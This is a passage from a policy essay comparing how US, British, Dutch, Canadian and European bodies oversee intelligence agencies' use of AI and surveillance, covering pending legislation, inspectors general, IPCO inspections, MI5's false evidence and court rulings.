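|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer for the intelligence community | Gives the officer more duties, such as reviewing how agencies test AI | Creates the post in law, as the director's chief adviser on AI |
| Access to frontier models, the most advanced AI | Lets outside researchers test models at an NSA facility if the vendors agree | "Significantly" increases funding, but the public text gives no amount |
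| Financial audits | The committee's summary lists no similar measure | Presses agencies to get a clean audit and bans them from hiding financial information from the committees |
| Inspectors general | Must quickly give security guidance to whistleblowers who want to contact the committees | Gives the community's inspector general law enforcement powers |

The House Intelligence Committee wants to create the post of AI officer at ODNI by law. Congress has already told this officer to set testing standards, and under ICD 505 agencies send the officer their waivers. But no law creates the post, and Federal News Network reports that it is unclear whether anyone holds it. If nobody does, ODNI may have no one whose main job is to question the waivers. The committee also wants to fund wider use of frontier models, and that funding could take effect long before a new officer had built up a staff.

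The Senate's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would give overseers more information about how agencies use AI. Every 180 days, the director would have to send the committees a classified report on new uses that any agency was considering for the following year, including the risks, the tests already done and the tests still needed. Under this requirement, the committees might have learned about the CIA's machine-written report before it was produced. The bill also covers "high-impact" uses but lets the executive branch define that term, and the executive branch dropped one definition when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum.

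The bill would write most of ICD 203 into law for reports that draw on all types of intelligence. A director who disliked the standards, perhaps after a dispute like the one over Venezuela, could no longer amend them on their own. Most such reports of 300 words or more would need a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. The President's Daily Brief would be exempt. These sections would be convenient for reviewers, but a language model could write a convincing one even for a weak report.

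After the Minab strike, the most relevant parts of the bill are those on lethal targeting. Any AI output used to develop intelligence for targeting would need a prominent label naming the model, its task and someone who could answer questions. This rule would not cover a purely diplomatic or economic assessment. The director would also have to tell the committees whether and how users learn about a tool's limits, including which databases it cannot reach. At Minab, the note of the building's new use was reportedly in a tool not linked to the target database.

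For other intelligence, the bill only calls for the community's AI officer to study whether agencies should mark information that AI has generated or changed. The director would also have to consider requiring logs of what AI agents do, but the bill's definition of an agent excludes systems that only give information or advice to a person. A chatbot that drafted key judgments for an analyst would therefore not need a log, although a program that searched a database by itself might. This exclusion makes sense for preventing computer accidents, since the chatbot cannot delete a file, but it is a poor fit for overseeing analysis because the chatbot's draft may influence a decision about war.

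The bill's process for tracking AI incidents has a similar gap. It covers security failures, such as an intruder tampering with a model, but would probably not cover a model that misidentified a ship's cargo without any tampering.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can often look more closely than Congress can. The intelligence community's inspector general has a legal right to the records needed for an investigation and can question employees. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

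The House bill would add the law enforcement powers that inspectors general in cabinet departments have, which generally include making searches and arrests. Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, argued in a statement for a closed meeting in June 2026 that these powers could have exposed past abuses sooner and preserved evidence. A Republican member had introduced a separate bill for the same purpose that month, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

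These powers would help if someone had deleted prompts to hide a fraud, but they would do little to show whether events forecast as "likely" by a model happen often enough to justify that label. To check that, an inspector general needs staff who understand forecasting and software, and the agency must have kept the forecasts.

An inspector general also needs to be able to criticise an agency without losing the job. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State Departments, which both contain intelligence agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the removals were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued, partly because the president could remove them again after giving notice. The offices kept their staff and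 legal powers, but the removals may make their new leaders more reluctant to criticise agencies.

### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that removing two of the three was unlawful, but an appeals court then suspended his ruling.

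The board's staff kept working and, on 2 April 2026, published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The report lists Williams as the only member and notes that no board with a quorum voted on it. A full board had approved the project in December 2024, and a policy from October 2024 allowed publication without a quorum. A new project on AI in intelligence analysis would presumably need the same kind of approval, so the lack of a quorum may affect new projects more than those already approved.

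The 2026 report is quite favourable to the programme. It found that the agencies followed their targeting rules more than 99.8 percent of the time from 2021 to 2024, and that Section 702 information reported by the NSA appeared in 63 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. It also found that FBI searches about sensitive people and groups, such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The figures do not show how many of these were justified.

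The staff limited themselves to what had changed since 2023. Their executive summary mentions the privacy risks of the FBI's "previous use" of a filter, although the surveillance court had reportedly objected to similar tools again two weeks earlier. They gave Congress and the White House a classified version with much more information. A full board could have added dissenting views to the public version. Members disagreed openly in the board's 2023 report on the programme about whether searches for Americans should need a judge's approval.

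The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024, and its staff published a report on face recognition at airports in 2025. It does not appear to have published a study of AI-written assessments. Its legal mandate is counterterrorism, so even with all its seats filled, it would have little authority over a report about a Chinese ship, though it could examine software that labels people as terrorists.

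### What would an inspection need?

Suppose an inspector wants to know why an AI system judged that the imported centrifuges were "likely" for enrichment. The inspector would need the email and cargo list, the prompt, the model version, its first draft, and the system's record on similar questions. A cleared engineer could then run the same material through the same model with the prompt reworded and see whether the conclusion changed.

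| What the inspector needs | What current law secures |
|---|---|
| Sources behind the judgment | Inspectors general have a right to them; committees often have to negotiate |
| Prompts, searches and first drafts | No general duty to log them; Section 702 requires a record of search terms about Americans |
| The exact version of the model | Policies must cover audit documents, but the law does not require agencies to keep old versions |
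| Test results and error rates | Agencies must track performance but need not send the results to Congress |
| Technical staff | No guaranteed number for the committees, inspectors general or the board |

General federal records laws may protect some prompts and drafts, but agencies could disagree about which ones count as records. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206 is more specific about AI conversations that analysts cite, though the Director of National Intelligence can change it without Congress.

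The right to see records is therefore stronger than the duty to create them. An inspector general is entitled to the first draft, but the agency can truthfully answer that the software never saved one. Congress could fix this fairly easily by requiring agencies to keep such records for any judgment that reaches a policymaker or commander. Storing old models may be harder, especially when a vendor runs them on its own computers. The model contract terms that agencies must now receive could help if they included a right to test an old version for a few years.

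The committees also need people who can understand the records, and they can get some help from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. In its 2026 report, the Senate committee asked that office to examine how the intelligence agencies help vet visas for Chinese students and researchers, with a briefing due within 180 days. The committee could request a similar audit of one AI drafting tool. The auditors would need clearances, access to the classified network, and permission to choose their own sample.

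## How do other democracies oversee AI in their intelligence agencies?

Some overseers in other democracies can order an agency to switch off a faulty system. American inspectors general can read an agency's records and criticise what they find, but they do not have this power. Depending on the country, overseers outside the United States may approve an activity before it begins, inspect it while it is running, order it to stop, or only report on it afterwards.

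These powers help overseers catch different mistakes. Suppose an agency wants software to search millions of customs records for buyers like the one in the invented centrifuge case. A judge who reads the plan in advance can reject it as too intrusive, while an inspector who examines the software in use is more likely to notice that it confuses two companies with similar names.

| Country | Who approves in advance | Who inspects | Who can order a stop |
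|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FISC, for certain surveillance | Inspectors general and Justice Department lawyers | The FISC |
| United Kingdom | Judicial commissioners, after a minister signs | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office | Commissioners, by refusing a warrant or its renewal; a complaints tribunal |
| Netherlands | The TIB, a review board, after a minister signs | The CTIVD, a supervisory committee | The CTIVD, in some investigations and after complaints |
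| Canada | The Federal Court or the Intelligence Commissioner, depending on the activity | The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | The court or commissioner, by refusing permission |

### The British double lock

Britain has three main intelligence agencies. MI5 works mostly inside the country, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) runs human sources abroad, and GCHQ intercepts communications. The agencies normally need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to intercept someone's messages or hack a device. Under what officials call the double lock, a minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then decides whether to approve it.

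The commissioners and the inspectors who later check what the agencies did both belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whereas the FISC has no inspectors of its own. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO's new warrant system will let a commissioner flag a warrant for inspection.

IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024 and carried out 393 inspections. It oversees about 600 public authorities, including police forces and councils, so only part of this work concerned the intelligence agencies. Its budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

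Inspectors from Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) have a legal right to see documents. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary became the first official to refuse access, and Sir Brian Leveson, who heads IPCO, challenged the decision. He received the documents in September 2024. An agency could replace an AI model several times during a delay that long.

People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it happened. The tribunal can cancel warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation, though it often hears the agencies' evidence in secret. IPCO must tell people about a serious error that affected them if it considers disclosure to be in the public interest. No error met the definition of "serious" in 2024, but four did in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory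 Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The United States has no comparable official whose job includes telling people they were flagged by mistake.

Parliament's own oversight is weaker. In a press notice, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC, 2025) complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own governance, resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of improvement.

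### What British inspectors ask about AI

The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) published its "scope of interest" in AI in March 2025. It covers software that helps staff apply for a warrant, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep, share or delete. It also includes off-the-shelf products and AI features inside ordinary software, whereas the US directive ICD 505 exempts most free public tools. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* reports that IPCO expects AI to have an early and significant impact on intelligence work, including analysis and assessment. But IPCO oversees the use of investigatory powers, so it would probably have no say over an analyst who asked a chatbot about public shipping records and wrote a false report about a cargo.

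A panel of six technical experts also advises IPCO, according to Computer Weekly, and panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024. The American committees and inspectors general have no guaranteed equivalent.

In April 2025, IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel wrote the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, a list of questions about the whole life of a model. Several concern problems that American agencies also have. One is whether there are too many results for people to realistically inspect. Others cover the effects of false positives, who may change a model's settings, and whether one model's output goes straight into another without a person looking at it. If GCHQ translated the shipping agent's email with one model and summarised it with a second, an inspector who asked that last question could discover that nobody had checked the ambiguous word between the two steps.

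The panel says its questions have no correct or incorrect answers and are neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. An agency therefore cannot fail the assessment. IPCO reports that it now uses its own AI framework during inspections, but the technology chapter of its 2024 report gives no example of an agency changing or withdrawing a system as a result.

### Training a model on bulk data

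A bulk personal dataset, such as a telephone directory or a set of travel records, contains information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to an intelligence agency. The UK Parliament amended the rules for these datasets in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, partly because agencies had found the existing rules too slow for information that was already public.

Part 7A of the amended law covers datasets in which people have a low expectation of privacy, or none. Once a judicial commissioner approves a category of these datasets, the agency can add datasets that fit it without seeking approval for each one. The agencies showed IPCO some draft categories before the law took effect. IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined the categories, and this kind of early review can prevent mistakes that an inspector would otherwise find a year later.

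IPCO and the Home Office also discussed whether an agency's purpose affects how private the data is. The government's draft code of practice suggested that it could, for example when an agency used data to build and test machine-learning models. IPCO agreed, but noted that the purpose might also count against the agency. If GCHQ collected a million public social media posts, it could use them to teach a model slang, or to train one that predicts which users sympathise with a banned group. The posts would be equally public, but most people would find the second use much more intrusive.

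Part 7B lets agencies examine datasets that somebody else holds, with a warrant under the double lock. IPCO warned that the agencies may know little about such a dataset in advance, and that auditing their access could often be technically impossible. The agencies also have a good reason not to leave the holder a record of whom they searched for. A commissioner's approval may be the only independent check on these searches, and the commissioner has to decide without knowing much about the data.

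### Exemptions and the official reply

Privacy International, a campaign group, published two studies of British agencies' use of AI on 3 November 2026. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, finds that the agencies are probably using AI for summarising, translation, sentiment analysis, profiling and picking out key information. The group acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so these findings are informed guesses.

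The group's legal findings are better supported because the laws are public. It reports that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act has serious gaps in covering AI. It wants Parliament to prohibit some uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making.

IPCO's report supports part of this criticism. A British agency must normally report a serious breach of personal data to the data protection regulator, but not if the breach is also an error under the Investigatory Powers Act. IPCO receives those reports instead, although it has no power to enforce data protection law. Leveson also calls the legislation a "complex patchwork" that is difficult to oversee and wants broader reform.

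The companion article, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That seems too strong for intercepted messages, which remain subject to warrants and inspections whatever software processes them. It is more plausible for purchased or public data and for writing assessments.

The government has not published a detailed answer to these findings. A week later, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, defended the investigatory powers in general at a London conference. In a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government described IPCO's 2024 report as "positive about how investigatory powers have been used".

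### Five people stopped at the border

IPCO's next annual report, published in October 2026, includes a case in which bad intelligence led officials to act against innocent people. GCHQ was using communications data for target discovery, which means finding people of interest it does not already know about. One internet application worked in an unusual way that made the method unreliable, so GCHQ linked some phone numbers or online accounts to the wrong people. Officers stopped five of them at ports or airports under counter-terrorism powers, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometric data, according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record.

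IPCO did not say whether GCHQ's method involved AI. It accepted that the agency could not have foreseen the problem and had acted quickly once it knew. The case still shows a limit of approving surveillance in advance. A commissioner can judge whether a search is necessary and proportionate, but is unlikely to know how an obscure application handles its users' traffic. Testing the method on known cases would be more likely to expose the error, if the cases included people who used the application.

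The public learned about these stops because IPCO published them, which is evidence that the British reporting system works to some extent. But inspectors had raised the problem in The Record's headline several years earlier, and GCHQ still could not say how many storage devices it had lost. GCHQ says it has now acted on all of IPCO's recommendations.

### MI5's wrong assurances

The British system has twice failed more seriously because MI5 gave its overseers wrong information. In February 2019 MI5 told IPCO that it could not be sure it was deleting intercepted data on time from one of its computer systems. It had known about the risks for years. Judicial commissioners had meanwhile approved warrants partly because of MI5's assurances about how it would handle the data. Lord Justice Fulford, who then headed IPCO, called MI5's handling "undoubtedly unlawful".

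The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until April 2019, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. It did not cancel the warrants or make MI5 destroy the data. A tribunal may be reluctant to use such powers when an agency depends on the system involved, and agencies could soon depend on AI.

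The second failure concerned an informant known as Agent X, a right-wing extremist who abused a former partner known as Beth. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications told a BBC journalist that X was an informant. MI5 later gave courts sworn evidence that it had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether someone is an informant. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal notes that the truth emerged only because the journalist produced notes and recordings in late 2024. By then, MI5 had misled the tribunal, the High Court, IPCO and the special advocates (security-cleared lawyers who argue against the government in secret hearings).

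According to the Centre for Women’s Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence*, written by Beth's lawyers, the false evidence led the tribunal in her case to decide wrongly that it could hear MI5's defence in secret. In July 2025, High Court judges said their impression was that the facts had been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5", as quoted in the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. The judges rejected MI5's first investigation of itself and asked IPCO to conduct an independent one.

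IPCO's deputy head, Sir John Goldring, led the Agent X investigation. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings of serious and systemic failures. Several people in MI5 knew that the official account was false, and the file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted further questions. When IPCO asked, MI5 relied on the wrong answers it had already given the court. This resembles circular reporting. Software that drafted an agency's replies from its earlier ones could spread a false account in the same way.

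In 2022, IPCO's inspectors examined MI5's handling of Agent X, an informant. They found significant failings and required immediate changes, but they did not discover that MI5 had lied about a telephone conversation. An inspector who relied on an agency's own description of an AI system could be misled in the same way.

The consequences for MI5 have been modest so far. It apologised and paid Beth compensation. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, though police can still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

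### The Dutch power to order a stop

The Netherlands divides approval and inspection between two independent bodies. After a minister authorises an intrusive operation, such as hacking, the three-member TIB decides whether the permission is lawful. If it says no, the agency may not proceed. The CTIVD then supervises what the agencies do and investigates complaints.

Under this arrangement, a hacking group can switch servers in hours while the agency pursuing it waits for another decision. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 therefore moved some checks from the TIB to the CTIVD for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. In return, the CTIVD gained the power to stop an operation and have the agency destroy the data. Agencies and ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

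Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the plans because he thought they weakened the check on an operation before it caused any harm. His objection is strong for hacking, where an intrusion cannot be undone. For an AI system that changes with each update, supervision during use may be more valuable than a check beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that binding powers matter. In 2020 the CTIVD concluded that the agencies were keeping certain bulk datasets unlawfully, but ministers did not accept all of its recommendations. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then complained. The CTIVD's decisions on complaints are binding, and in June 2022 it ordered the agencies to destroy five datasets.

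Dutch law also forbids the intelligence agencies from acting against a person solely because of an automated data analysis. This is clearer than anything in NSPM-11. But an agency could comply by having an officer glance at the result, so the CTIVD would have to check how long officers spent reviewing results and how often they disagreed with the software.

### Canada reviews AI across the government

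Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has opened the broadest known review of AI in this field. It announced the review in a letter dated 27 October, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The review covers how departments define, use and govern AI in national security and intelligence work. NSIRA may request interviews and access to systems, and may inspect some technical systems independently. By law it can see everything the departments hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except cabinet confidences.

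NSIRA copied the letter to the heads of about 20 organisations, including the police, the tax agency and the food inspection agency. NSIRA can review any activity of Canada's two main intelligence agencies, so one team could follow an AI-generated judgment from an intercepted email to a finished assessment. In the United States, several overseers would share that work.

The review also began early. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which counters espionage and terrorism, planned to start a trial of AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). Logging is easier to add to a trial than to a system that hundreds of analysts already use.

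NSIRA has not published findings from the review, so nobody outside government can yet judge how well it works. NSIRA sends each classified report to the relevant ministers and publishes a summary, with the departments' replies, in its annual report. Departments do not have to follow its recommendations. Resources may also limit NSIRA's work, since its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* lists 54 staff for all its reviews and complaints.

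An older case suggests that a review body can help even when it cannot give orders. From 2006, CSIS ran a data analysis centre that kept information about people who were not themselves threats, such as records of their communications with a target. CSIS collected the data under Federal Court warrants but did not properly tell the judges that it was keeping it. The judges learned this from a report by the committee that NSIRA later replaced. In 2016, Justice Simon Noël ruled that CSIS had kept the data illegally and had breached its duty of candour to the court.

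Noël is now Canada's Intelligence Commissioner and must approve certain activities before they begin, including some dataset collection. He is well placed to know what an application might leave out.

### What European law still requires

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it also covers private companies working for an intelligence agency. If the police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. A European police force that used a chatbot for a football assessment, as West Midlands Police did, could not rely on the exclusion, though the Act would not necessarily treat the chatbot as high-risk.

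The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence.

Older human rights law therefore matters more here. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that countries may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards at every stage. An independent body must authorise the interception at the outset. Countries must also have rules for selecting, examining, sharing and deleting the material, and must provide for independent supervision and later review of the operation. The court found that Britain's earlier system had violated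 the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved the interception. Britain had already corrected that fault before the ruling by introducing the double lock.

The judges thought that intrusion grows as material moves from automatic collection to an analyst who reads it, and that safeguards should be strongest at that last stage. But a language model could summarise a million people's messages before an analyst opened any of them, and a government might argue that little intrusion had occurred because nobody had read them. The court has not decided how its test applies to such a system.

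The European Union's Court of Justice has been more specific about automation. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court considered a French law that made telecoms companies analyse their customers' data automatically to detect terrorist threats. It allowed this only in response to a serious threat to national security, with review by a court or an independent body whose decisions are binding. A person must also re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger data, the court ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human review.

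These rulings do not cover everything an intelligence agency does. The 2020 judgment applies when a government makes companies process data, but not when an agency intercepts messages with its own equipment. Neither ruling binds Britain, because it has left the EU. A similar rule in Britain might not have prevented the five people from being stopped at ports and airports, because an officer who rechecked the matches would have had no reason to suspect the application that caused them.
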